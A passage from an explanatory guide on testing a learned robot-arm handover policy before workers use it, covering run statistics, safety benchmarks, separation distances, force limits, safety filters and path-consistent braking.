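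The team should choose which of these people to record based on who is supposed to use the bench. Workers who are older, use a wheelchair or have a tremor may do this job, so the team should recruit them. Children and passing visitors have no reason to be within reach of the arm. Recording them next to a half-trained robot would be dangerous, and a few examples wouldn't cover what they might do. The arm should stop when they come close, and the equipment that detects them should not depend on the policy.

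## Testing the policy before release

Before anyone works opposite the robot arm for a whole shift, the team needs to know how often the arm fails and how often it touches someone when it shouldn't. A few good runs aren't enough to estimate either rate, and a tester who hopes the new version will do better can easily excuse a bad run after watching it. The team should therefore write down the rules for judging runs before the first one.

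### Rules to write down first

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, a guide by Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), includes a good example of a test report. The testers compared two policies on a two-armed robot that had to put an energy bar on a tray. They chose ten starting arrangements and restored each one by laying a reference picture over the live camera image. Each policy did 20 runs, 12 on one day and 8 on another, and the evaluator didn't know which policy was in control. A run succeeded if it ended with the bar on the tray and the tray on the table. Collisions with other items did not count as failures.

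That last rule does little harm with an energy bar, but at the invented bench it would hide the most important results. The bench team should give every run separate scores for success and harm, and fix the following in advance:

- The version under test, including its execution horizon, speed and camera positions.
- The starting arrangements of tray, tool and hand.
- The partners, what the team has told them, and whether they appear in the training data.
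- Success, for example that the worker holds the right tool by the handle within 15 seconds and didn't have to pull it free.
- Harm, meaning any unintended touch on a person, or a force on the dummy hand above a set limit.
- A near miss, for example a blade passing within three centimetres of a finger, or an arm that keeps advancing after the hand has withdrawn.
- The number of runs, and what ends the test early.

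Someone who doesn't know which version ran should score the video, as in Toyota's blind trials. The team should also alternate between versions during a session. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of data collection on real robots, cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and then, after an unrelated change to the lab, in none of eight from the same starting positions. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about once in 500 times. If the team had tested the old version before that change and the new one after it, they would have blamed the new version for the failures.

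### What a given number of runs can establish

Suppose the robot completes 18 of 20 test handovers. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%, which corresponds to between about 5 and 127 failures in a shift of 400 handovers.

Collisions need their own calculation. If each run has the same chance p of a collision and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without one is

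(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that hits the person's hand in 14% of handovers has just under a 5% chance of completing 20 handovers without a hit. After 20 clean runs, the team can therefore rule out hit rates of 14% or more with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates.

| Runs without a collision | Collision rates ruled out | Collisions per shift at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | above 14% | 56 |
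| 100 | above 3% | 12 |
| 299 | above 1% | 4 |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% | 0.4 |

If a robot completes n runs without a collision, the team can be 95% confident that its collision rate is below roughly 3/n. A team that sees one collision needs more runs, 473 in total, to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%.

At one run a minute, 2,995 runs take 50 hours, and even if none of them ends in a collision, the collision rate could still be two per five-shift week. Near misses happen more often than collisions, so a short test can estimate their rate more precisely. If 5% of handovers include a near miss, 300 runs will contain about 15. However, a version with fewer near misses doesn't necessarily have fewer collisions, since the two may have different causes.

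### Why more runs with one worker don't help

All of these figures apply only to the conditions tested, and changing the objects can be enough to invalidate them. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), Snyder, Hancock and colleagues report that their robot cleaned up a spill in 80% of 50 runs with a white towel and a short blue mug, like those in its training data. With a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, the same policy succeeded in 28% of 50 runs. More runs with the original objects would have made the 80% estimate more precise but would not have shown how the policy performs with different ones.

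The same thing can happen with people. Suppose one worker in ten holds a hand in a way that makes the robot hit it in 20% of handovers, and the robot never hits anyone else. The average collision rate is 2%. If the team does 300 runs with one randomly chosen worker, there is a 90% chance that this worker doesn't have the habit. The test will then show no collisions, and the team will wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1%. If the team instead does ten runs with each of 30 workers, the chance of seeing no collisions falls to about 6%.

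For a fault that affects only some people, the number of people who test the robot matters more than the number of runs. If the fault appears whenever an affected person uses the robot, 12 people without a problem rule out only faults that affect more than 22% of people, and 30 rule out those that affect more than about 10%. A small factory can avoid this uncertainty by having everyone who will use the bench test the robot, including new employees as they arrive.

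### Comparing two versions

When a team compares a new version of a policy with the old one, repeatedly checking for a significant difference and stopping once one appears produces too many false alarms. For example, the team might do ten runs with each version, check whether the difference is significant, and do ten more if it isn't. Each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. If the two policies are equally good and the team checks at five evenly spaced points, it has about a 14% chance of declaring a winner at some point, even though each check has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

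A *sequential test* allows for the repeated checks. The version that Snyder and colleagues developed, called STEP, works as follows:

1. The team chooses the largest number of runs it is willing to do with each policy, say 50, and the overall chance of a false alarm, say 5%.
2. The software spreads the 5% evenly over the 50 rounds, so each round may add at most 0.1% to the risk.
3. For each round, it calculates how likely every possible pair of success counts would be if the policies were equally good. It marks as many of these pairs as it can as stopping points without exceeding the risk allowed so far.
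4. The team runs each policy once, looks up the two totals, and either stops or does another round.
5. If it reaches 50 rounds without hitting a stopping point, the test ends without a decision.

Snyder and colleagues tried this on two versions of a towel-folding policy, one trained for much longer than the other. The success rates over 50 runs each were 56% and 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 runs per policy, depending on the maximum number of runs chosen beforehand, and saved more than half of the runs.

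Small differences take far more runs to detect. In another experiment, a robot placed a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 runs when distracting objects appeared one time in five, and in 59% of 100 runs when they appeared two times in five. STEP reached no decision, but an undecided test does not show that two versions are equally good. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if those were the true rates, they would have needed to allow up to about 500 runs for each condition.

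STEP accepts only pass-or-fail results, while *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to richer scores, such as partial credit. Testing the old and new policies from the same starting arrangements also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose each policy tries the same 50 arrangements. Both succeed on 35, both fail on five, only the new one succeeds on nine, and only the old one succeeds on one. A *paired test* uses only the ten arrangements where the results differ. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, would happen about 2% of the time. Comparing the totals of 44 and 36 without pairing gives a probability of about 8%, which most researchers wouldn't call significant. Pairing is less exact with a live partner, because nobody offers a hand the same way twice.

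None of these methods makes it practical to compare how often two versions of a policy cause rare harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved the collision rate from 1% to 0.5% of runs, a team would need about 4,700 runs with each version.

### Sharing tests between laboratories

One laboratory has a limited number of rooms, objects and testers, so *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the testing over seven universities that owned the same model of robot arm. Evaluators were free to choose the scene and the task, and a central server assigned two policies without naming them. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting positions, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, and recorded which was better and why.

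The software turns these preferences into a ranking. In the basic method, each policy has a rating, and the chance that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B is

1 / (1 + e^−(rating of A − rating of B))

so a lead of one point corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of the task, since a task that defeats both policies reveals little about either.

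To check the paired-comparison method, evaluators ran all seven policies on each of 612 tasks (4,284 runs), and the average scores served as a reference. Rankings from paired comparisons matched this reference better than rankings from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The reference came from the same scenes as the comparisons, which gave the new method some advantage, but those scenes varied widely, and a general-purpose policy has to handle that variety.

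A shared ranking can help a team choose a starting model. It is less useful for finding out why a robot fails, because evaluators change many conditions at once. Their preferences are also a poor guide to safety. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators often gave two policies equal scores but preferred the one that moved faster or more confidently, and most of the people who built radios with Xu and colleagues' robot preferred the setting in which it bumped more hands. Bench tests can adopt one precaution from the shared ranking, where a specially trained evaluator runs a new policy in a few scenes, ready to intervene, before it goes to other sites.

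Shared tests also depend on connecting each policy to the test software correctly. A policy trained on images with the colours stored in one order may fail if the software supplies them in another, and nobody could tell the cause from the score. *XPolicyLab* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a common format for images, robot positions and actions. Connecting 42 policies separately to three test environments would take 126 pieces of software, whereas the common format needs 45, one for each policy and one for each environment. In a small trial, six engineers took a median of more than five hours to connect a policy from scratch and about two hours with the common format.

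### How well simulation predicts real results

A simulator can run thousands of tests overnight without endangering anyone, but the scores depend heavily on how varied the simulated scenes are. On the RoboTwin benchmark, which has 50 two-armed tasks, the policy with the best score in clean scenes succeeded 77.8% of the time there but only 1.9% of the time in randomised scenes. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came third in clean scenes, at 70.7%, but succeeded 46.0% of the time in randomised ones, so a team that looked only at the clean scores would have chosen the wrong policy for a cluttered bench.

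*XPolicyLab* reports results from RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. π0.5 ranked fifth in simulation and first on the real robots, where it succeeded in about 23 of 180 runs. The two leaderboards have different tasks and partly different entrants, which explains part of the difference in rank. Still, a team can't assume that the policy that ranks first in simulation will perform best on its own robot.

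A learned world model came much closer in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). The researchers used six policies that had each run in the same 90 real sessions. For every session, they gave the world model the first camera image and the policy's sequence of actions, and it generated a video of the predicted outcome. A language model then judged from the video whether the task had succeeded. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, where 1 is perfect.

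This is an impressive result for ranking policies, though the developers reported it themselves and it rests on six averages. The model also received the actions as input, so it didn't have to predict how a policy would respond to a scene it had generated. A model can predict average success well and still fail to predict the one run in 1,000 that ends with a blade touching a knuckle. For the bench, simulation is most useful for finding failures with little effort. The team should then reproduce those failures on the real arm and measure contact rates there.

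### Physical hazards in LIBERO-Safety

Some benchmarks test safety as well as task completion. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 75 simulated tasks in five groups. Four test physical safety: gripping an object by the right part, working with a simulated person, avoiding obstacles on a table, and avoiding a hand that holds an object in mid-air. The fifth tests whether a model recognises a dangerous instruction.

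Each group has three levels. The middle level usually shifts positions or adds movement, and the hardest uses something missing from the fine-tuning data, such as a new obstacle. The simulator ends a run as soon as the robot breaks a safety condition, for example by touching a forbidden object or squeezing too hard, and counts the run as a failure. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. π0.5 did best overall, with these success rates:

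| Group | Basic | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping the right part | 78.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Working with a simulated person | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Avoiding obstacles on a table | 58.0% | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Avoiding a hand in mid-air | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |

At the hardest level of the mid-air task, 10.0% of runs ended in a collision. About 39% failed without a collision, often because the arm hesitated, wandered or got stuck. A planning program with perfect knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87% of runs and never collided, so most of the tasks were possible.

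The safety improvement that Cui and colleagues attribute to more data could easily be chance if each figure comes from their standard 150 runs. The collision rate was 12.7% for 50 demonstrations per task, which would be 19 collisions, against 15 for 500 demonstrations. A different experiment shows more clearly why collisions should be counted separately from successes. Rearranging the objects on the table barely changed π0.5's success rate, from 58.0% to 56.3%, while its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%.

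In a test of dangerous instructions, two other models received a still picture and a written request and had to classify the action as safe or unsafe. One refused 80% of openly harmful requests but only 20% of those with a subtle danger. The other refused 56% and 36%, respectively. The score counts only refusals of dangerous requests, so a model that refused all requests, even safe ones, would get 100%.

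π0.5's high scores with a simulated person don't mean that it is ready for the bench. The hardest level of that group changes the wording of the instruction but doesn't make the person less predictable. The benchmark's moving hands follow a line or a circle at a steady speed, whatever the robot does.

### Actions that are dangerous only in context

A robot can carry out a motion correctly and still do something dangerous. For example, pushing a plug-shaped object into a harmless slot takes the same skill as pushing it into a live socket. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of simulated scenes that require nearly the same motion, where only one of the two is safe. If a policy completes the safe task and avoids the dangerous one, lack of skill can't explain why it avoided the dangerous one.

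Researchers designed 51 scenarios and tested ten pairs of safe and dangerous tasks on four vision-language-action models (VLAs), which they had fine-tuned only on safe demonstrations. As the models improved at the safe tasks during training, they also completed the dangerous ones more often. By the end of training, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded in 36% of safe runs and 33% of dangerous runs.

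Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each run got. A run counted as an *attempt* if the gripper came within ten centimetres of the relevant object, and as a *commit* if the robot reached a position from which the harm was nearly unavoidable. π0 committed in 61% of the dangerous runs, almost twice as often as it completed the dangerous action. When it committed but didn't complete the action, it may have dropped the object or missed by a little. On the socket task, a model called NORA completed the dangerous action slightly less often than another called VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but committed more often (62% against 46%). Ranking the two by completed harm would have made NORA look safer. The bench team's near-miss count has the same purpose.

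The problem also occurred on a real robot arm, where π0 completed 46.0% of safe runs and 39.6% of dangerous ones across five kinds of task, with 100 runs per instruction. A soft mannequin replaced the baby, and an operator stood by with an emergency stop. Chen and colleagues then added *refusal demonstrations*, in which the arm starts towards the object but returns to a safe position before the point of commitment. After training on equal numbers of safe and refusal demonstrations, the robot completed 47.4% of safe runs and 0.4% of dangerous ones.

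That 0.4% is two runs in 500, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. It also covers only dangers for which the training data included a refusal. In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from pairs that looked alike, such as handing a baby a safe or an unsafe object. In another approach, a separate vision-language model checked each request. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but no threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet. It also raised a false alarm in a third of the safe fire-related scenes.

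The bench team can build its own pairs of test scenes. For example, a seated worker holds out an open palm in one scene, and in the other a child-sized dummy leans over the bench with its palm in the same place. The robot should stop in the second scene.

Neither benchmark includes a live human partner, who might flinch, pull on a screwdriver or misread what the robot is about to do. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how people can also attack a robot through its training data, cameras or instructions.

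### A test plan for the bench

The plan below introduces people only after the arm has passed every test without them. It assumes the team has listed six dangerous situations.

| Stage | Partner | Runs | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody within reach | 100 | The arm stays inside its limits and every test of the stop button works |
| 2 | Still dummy hand | 300 | No harmful contact |
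| 3 | Dummy hand on a second arm, with early reaches and withdrawals | 300 | No harmful contact |
| 4 | The same dummy, in each dangerous situation | 50 each | No harmful contact |
| 5 | Four people from the training data | 25 each | No unintended touch |
| 6 | Thirty people the robot has not met | 10 each | No unintended touch |

This comes to 1,400 runs, or about 23 hours at one run a minute. Stages 1 to 3 should include the five-minute waiting tests described earlier. In stages 5 and 6, the partners use blunt tools, and the safety filter and protective stop stay on. If either the filter or the stop intervenes, the team should record a near miss even if the handover then succeeds, because otherwise the protection would hide the policy's mistakes.

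Stage 4 provides much stronger evidence about rare dangers than ordinary runs can. In the earlier example, a resting hand is in the arm's way in one of every 1,000 handovers. Fifty clean runs with a dummy hand in that position rule out a collision rate above about 6% in that situation. Across all handovers, that limit is about one such collision in 17,000, or one every 43 shifts. Ordinary testing would need more than 50,000 clean runs to establish the same limit. The calculation assumes that the estimate of one in 1,000 is right and that the dummy behaves enough like a real hand.

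If the robot makes harmful contact at any stage, the team should find the cause, change the policy or the setup, and start again from stage 1. Earlier clean runs don't count for the new version, because a fix for one fault can introduce another. The team must also record every failed attempt, because repeating the test makes a lucky pass more likely. A robot with a true collision rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 299 runs without a collision, but a 23% chance of doing so at least once if the team repeats the test up to five times with changes that don't lower the collision rate.

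The 30 people in stage 6 should differ in height, handedness and experience. Ten handovers are too few for anyone to become careless, so a few of them should then work whole shifts. Tests with the real screwdrivers should come last, starting with slow handovers.

A policy that passes every stage, including 300 runs without contact, could still touch a worker in up to 1% of runs, or about four times a shift. Testing with people's hands can't bring that limit low enough, so engineers have to prevent injuries with safety functions they can show to be reliable no matter how the policy behaves.

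## Safeguards that act while the robot runs

A policy can respond to a moving hand only when it receives a new camera image. At the longer setting in Xu and colleagues' radio study, the robot carried out 12 actions between images at 15 actions a second, which took 0.8 seconds. It also bumped more hands at this setting. Safety calculations usually assume that a person moves at 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk. At that speed, a hand travels 1.28 metres in 0.8 seconds, so it could start well outside the arm's reach and end up under the gripper before the policy responded.

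With four actions per image, the hand still travels 43 centimetres. Even a policy that received images continuously could produce a dangerous motion, because behaviour cloning trains it to imitate the demonstrator and never tests a safety condition. The safeguard therefore has to be separate from the policy, with its own measurement of where people are, a faster response than the policy's, and the ability to override the policy's output.

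### Keeping the arm far enough away

*Speed and separation monitoring* stops the arm before a person can reach it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains that factories usually do this with a light curtain, a screen of beams around the robot that triggers a stop when someone crosses it. In the invented bench example, the worker sits inside the screen, so the arm would never move. The alternative is to track the person continuously and compare their distance from the arm with the minimum safe distance at that moment.

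*Safe physical HRI* (2019) and Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, both give the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the specification that set out this calculation for robots. With the person's speed written out, the minimum distance is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the arm takes to stop, and B the distance it covers while braking. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z for errors in the measured positions of person and robot.

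Take an arm that moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds:

- the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m
- the arm covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it starts to brake
- the arm covers ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m while braking

The total is 0.89 metres, before the allowances C and Z. Most of it comes from the person's movement. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres.

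The arm can come closer if it moves more slowly. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to give the highest permitted speed at a given distance. Bricher and Müller add that the specification assumes the person moves at 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre if nothing measures their speed. With the same reaction time and braking, the example arm may move at 0.78 m/s when the person is 0.7 metres away, 0.40 m/s just inside half a metre, and 0.14 m/s at 0.3 metres, but it must be stationary at 0.2 metres.

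Equipment that reacts and stops faster shrinks these distances, but published figures need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation of 0.236 metres, before sensor allowances, for an arm that moves at 5 metres a second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds. The calculation uses a stopping distance of 5 centimetres, but braking steadily from 5 metres a second in 100 milliseconds would take 25 centimetres, which raises the separation to about 0.44 metres.

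The reaction time also has to be the worst case, not the average. To measure it, Bricher and Müller had the robot's controller flash a light bulb in front of the camera and timed how long the robot took to slow down. The delays were longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to happen twice.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes systems that let a robot keep working about 0.2 metres from a person. Every handover ends closer than that, so separation monitoring can protect the worker while the arm crosses the bench, but not while it hands over the part.

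### Limiting the force of contact

The delivery depends on *power and force limiting*, which permits contact as long as it is too gentle to injure. Engineers turn a limit on force into a limit on speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists what the conversion needs: the maximum force F for the body part, its stiffness k, and the effective masses of the robot, m_r, and of the body part, m_h. (An arm's effective mass is how heavy it feels at the point of contact, which changes with its pose.) If the body part behaves like a spring, the energy of the collision must not exceed what the spring stores at the maximum force:

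½ μ v² ≤ F² / 2k, where μ = m_r × m_h / (m_r + m_h)

A hand in open air moves away when the gripper hits it, so the collision involves only the combined mass μ. If the arm's effective mass is 4 kilograms and the hand's is 0.6, μ is 0.52 kilograms. If the hand is lying on the bench, it can't move away, and μ rises to the arm's full 4 kilograms. At the same force limit, the permitted speed is then a little over a third of the speed permitted for a hand in open air. The motors may also keep pushing after the impact, which the formula doesn't account for.

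*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, with its predecessor. The new edition incorporates the material from ISO/TS 15066 and distinguishes *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot clamps a body part, from *transient* contact, in which the body part can recoil. Anyone who claims to follow the standard must now apply the separation formula. An annex gives contact limits for 29 body regions. The annex is formally only informative, but the main text refers to the limits and requires a team to measure contact forces and pressures.

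In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) limited their robot's total kinetic energy, ½mv², to 0.265 joules when it might hit a free hand, 0.014 joules when it might clamp one, and 0.001 joules near an eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of 36, 8 and 2 centimetres a second.

The bench arm approaches at 25 centimetres a second, which is acceptable for a free hand but about three times the limit for a hand trapped against the bench. Crossing the last 20 centimetres at 8 centimetres a second would add 1.7 seconds to each handover, or 11 minutes over a shift of 400 handovers. Moving the delivery point past the edge of the bench is better, because there is nothing there to pin a hand against. The slower limit should still apply wherever clamping is possible.

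None of these speeds applies to an exposed screwdriver blade, because the safe energy also depends on the shape of the part that makes contact. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new standard calls for rounded edges, larger contact areas and soft surfaces. At the bench, the robot should therefore present the screwdriver handle first, with a guard over the tip.

Bricher and Müller combine the two methods. Their system tracks people with a depth camera and lets the robot move fast while everyone is far away. When someone comes close, the robot slows to a speed at which contact is permitted, rather than stopping. This shortened a screw-driving job by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe the work as a feasibility study, and the system isn't certified for use near people.

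### A filter that limits approach speed

Separation monitoring limits the speed of the whole arm, while a *safety filter* checks each motion from the policy against a stated condition and changes only those that would break it. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function h whose value is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary.

In one dimension the mathematics is short. Let d be the distance between gripper and hand, and suppose the gripper must stay 0.2 metres clear:

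h = d − 0.2

The filter lets h shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. With a gain of 2 per second, the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −2h

The distance shrinks at the arm's speed v plus the person's approach speed w, so the rate of change of h is −(v + w), and the condition becomes

v ≤ 2 × (d − 0.2) − w

At half a metre from a still hand, the arm may approach at up to 0.6 metres a second. If the hand is moving towards the arm at 0.5 metres a second, the limit falls to 0.1 metres a second. If the hand is moving at 1.6 metres a second, the limit is −1.0, so the arm has to back away at a metre a second, which it may not be able to do in time.

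When the hand is still, an arm that moves exactly at the speed cap loses 63% of its remaining clearance, measured from the 20-centimetre limit, every half second. If it starts half a metre from the hand, it is 31 centimetres away after half a second and 24 after a full second, and it never reaches 20. The guarantee holds if the arm can follow the commanded speeds, which here means slowing at up to 1.2 metres per second squared.

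The filter is more permissive than separation monitoring. Half a metre from a still hand, it allows the robot to move at 0.6 metres a second, while the separation formula allows about 0.4 because it assumes the hand could lunge at any moment. Both are still needed, because the filter responds to the motion it measures and the separation formula covers a sudden movement that hasn't begun.

Everything in the calculation except the gain and the 0.2 metres comes from sensors. If the camera places the hand 10 centimetres too far away, the arm will stop 10 centimetres from it instead of 20. If the filter measures the distance correctly but misses that the hand is approaching at 0.5 metres a second, it allows a speed of 0.6 metres a second when it should allow 0.1. If the gripper hides the fingers from the camera, the filter may have no value for d. The proof guarantees safety only with respect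 to the measured hand, so the real protection depends on how accurate the tracking is.

In three dimensions the filter has more freedom. It finds the motion closest to the policy's that satisfies the condition, by minimising

‖filtered motion − policy's motion‖²

The permitted motion closest to the commanded one often points partly sideways, so the filter steers the gripper around an obstacle as well as slowing it. This can put the arm on a path that no demonstrator used.

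### Fewer collisions, but not more safe successes

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a filter of this kind for a whole robot arm. Cameras and laser scanners map the occupied space. Software then computes h by solving Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution resembles the height of a rubber sheet that is fixed at zero along every obstacle and pushed up by air pressure everywhere else. The filter checks h at several hundred points on the arm and on whatever the gripper is holding.

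Updating a fine map of the whole workspace takes too long when obstacles move. With 1-centimetre cells throughout, one update took about a quarter of a second. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore use 3-centimetre cells everywhere and 1-centimetre cells only around the task, which cuts the update time to 8.5 milliseconds. On their real robot, π0.5 supplied a new chunk of actions ten times a second and the filter ran 150 times a second, so the filter could change a motion in the middle of a chunk.

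They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with added obstacles, in 1,600 runs per method. They compared it with VLSA, an older filter that surrounds the most likely obstacle with an ellipsoid and protects only the gripper. A safe success is a run that completes the task without a collision.

| Method | Success | No collision | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
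| VLSA | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA, but the difference in safe success could be due to chance. VLPSA mostly turned unsafe successes into safe failures. That is an improvement when the robot works near people, since a worker would rather wait for a bolt than be hit by the arm.

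Ignoring the held object lowered collision avoidance and safe success by 14 points each. At the bench, a filter that treated the gripper's fingertips as the end of the robot would not account for any of the screwdriver.

Even with the full filter, the robot collided in 8.8% of simulated runs, although the filter comes with a proof. The simulator gave it noiseless perception, but the filter still couldn't avoid obstacles that its sensors never observed, or protect an object that slipped in the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute other collisions to the way the simulator models contact. On real hardware, they added a limit on how fast an obstacle can move, because the map is always slightly out of date and the arm has a top speed. The robot put a banana into a bowl twice without a collision while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. This demonstration was too small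 to give a collision rate.

Some of the failures came from conflicts between the filter and the policy. When π0.5 tried to pick up an object that the filter had classed as an obstacle, the arm got stuck short of it. On the real robot, the researchers solved this by deleting the target object and its destination from the map. In a handover, the bolt's destination is the worker's palm. If a bench team deleted that hand from the map too, the filter would stop protecting it just as the gripper arrived. The team would need to switch to a speed and force limit for that hand, while still keeping the arm away from the worker's other hand, arms and face.

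### Training for the detour

The remaining difficulty is that a filter can keep the arm safe but prevent it from completing its task. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* with a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. In every test, an obstacle stood on the shortest path to the goal. Their filter located the obstacle with a camera, fitted an ellipsoid around it, and used a control barrier function to keep the gripper outside the ellipsoid.

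They fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. For each task, every policy learned from the same 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more of one of these kinds:

- *Ordinary.* Obstacles stood on the table but not in the way, and the demonstrator took the direct path.
- *Varied.* The table had no obstacles, and the demonstrator took curved paths or went wide to the left or right.
- *Avoidance.* An obstacle blocked the way, and the demonstrator went over it or around either side.

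The table gives safe success over 20 runs.

| Task and model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied, filter | Avoidance, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the filter, the policies trained on ordinary data hit the obstacle every time, although their training data included such obstacles. Adding the filter prevented the collisions, but π0.5 then put the sponge in the basket only once in 20 runs. The filter had pushed the arm to positions that no demonstration had covered, and the policy couldn't finish from there. When trained on the same number of demonstrations spread over more paths, it finished 13 to 15 times. That improvement is far too large to be due to chance, though chance could easily explain the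 difference between 13 and 15.

The number of different paths mattered more than the number of recordings. When Huang and colleagues cut the 150 additional demonstrations to 50, π0.5 still achieved 50% and 60% with the two kinds of more varied data. With the dataset size fixed, safe success rose as they increased the number of paths around the obstacle from one to three. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. A policy trained on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% for ordinary data alone.

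Varied data could not replace the filter. With the filter off, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after varied training and 65% after avoidance training. With obstacles of an unfamiliar kind, size or position, those figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, all 240 runs in the main comparison were free of collisions. That result is much stronger evidence than any single figure, which is based on 20 runs, but it applies only to stationary objects that the camera could locate.

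Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the situations the robot will meet under the filter. The proof assumes that the new demonstrations are already closer to those situations than the ordinary ones. This assumption depends on choosing the right variations, and only the experiments support their choice.

At the bench, the operator can easily demonstrate bringing bolts from the left, from the right and from above without staging anything dangerous. The policy will then have examples to follow when the filter moves the arm aside. The paths should differ for a reason the cameras can see, or the policy must at least be able to represent several alternatives, because otherwise it may average them.

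### Braking without leaving the path

Römer and colleagues avoid the detour altogether. With *path-consistent braking*, the safeguard can slow or stop the arm but never changes its route:

1. The policy outputs a chunk of actions, and software joins them into one smooth path.
2. As often as 1,000 times a second, the software takes the next small piece of that path and adds a braking motion to the end of it.
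3. It computes all the space the arm could occupy during this motion, and all the space the person could reach in the same time, given a maximum human speed and a margin for sensor error.
4. If the two don't overlap, the arm carries on. If they do, the arm carries on only where contact is permitted and its energy would be below the limit.
5. Otherwise the arm performs the last braking motion that passed the check.

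The guarantee holds because the arm always has a verified stop available. Stopping also keeps the arm on a path the policy proposed, so the next camera image resembles those the policy was trained on.

The researchers tried this on a real robot arm with 30 runs per setting. In one task, the robot sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. In another, it took a block from a person's moving hand. In a third, it put a fork into the mouth of a printed face.

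| Task and policy | Success without the safeguard | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% |

With the safeguard on, every success was also a safe success. Without it, safe success was 0% on all the tasks, and 56% of the time the arm was moving too fast for how close the person could get. These violations were not all collisions, but they show that a policy trained only on demonstrations doesn't learn to stay within the safety limits.

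On the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 43% of runs with a control barrier function filter and 80% with braking, which would be 13 and 24 runs out of 30. The plotted paths show the filter pushing the arm away from the person and into places where the policy couldn't recover. Huang and colleagues found the same failure with ordinary demonstrations.

Braking works because the person eventually moves. If a worker's elbow or a coffee mug stays in the way, the arm keeps waiting. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work, and Huang and colleagues give this indefinite wait as their reason for letting the filter leave the path. Nobody has compared braking with a filter whose policy learned from varied paths. Until someone does, braking looks like the better default for moving hands, and detours for objects that stay still.

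The method also requires a policy that still works when the arm is slowed. On the real robot, Römer and colleagues left speed out of the observations so that slow movement would not be unfamiliar to the policy. A policy with a memory of several frames can infer speed from the images, so slowed movement might be unfamiliar to it. A team that adopts the longer memory recommended for short execution horizons should include slow approaches and interrupted ones in its recordings, and test the policy with the brake on.

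### Detecting a failure before it finishes

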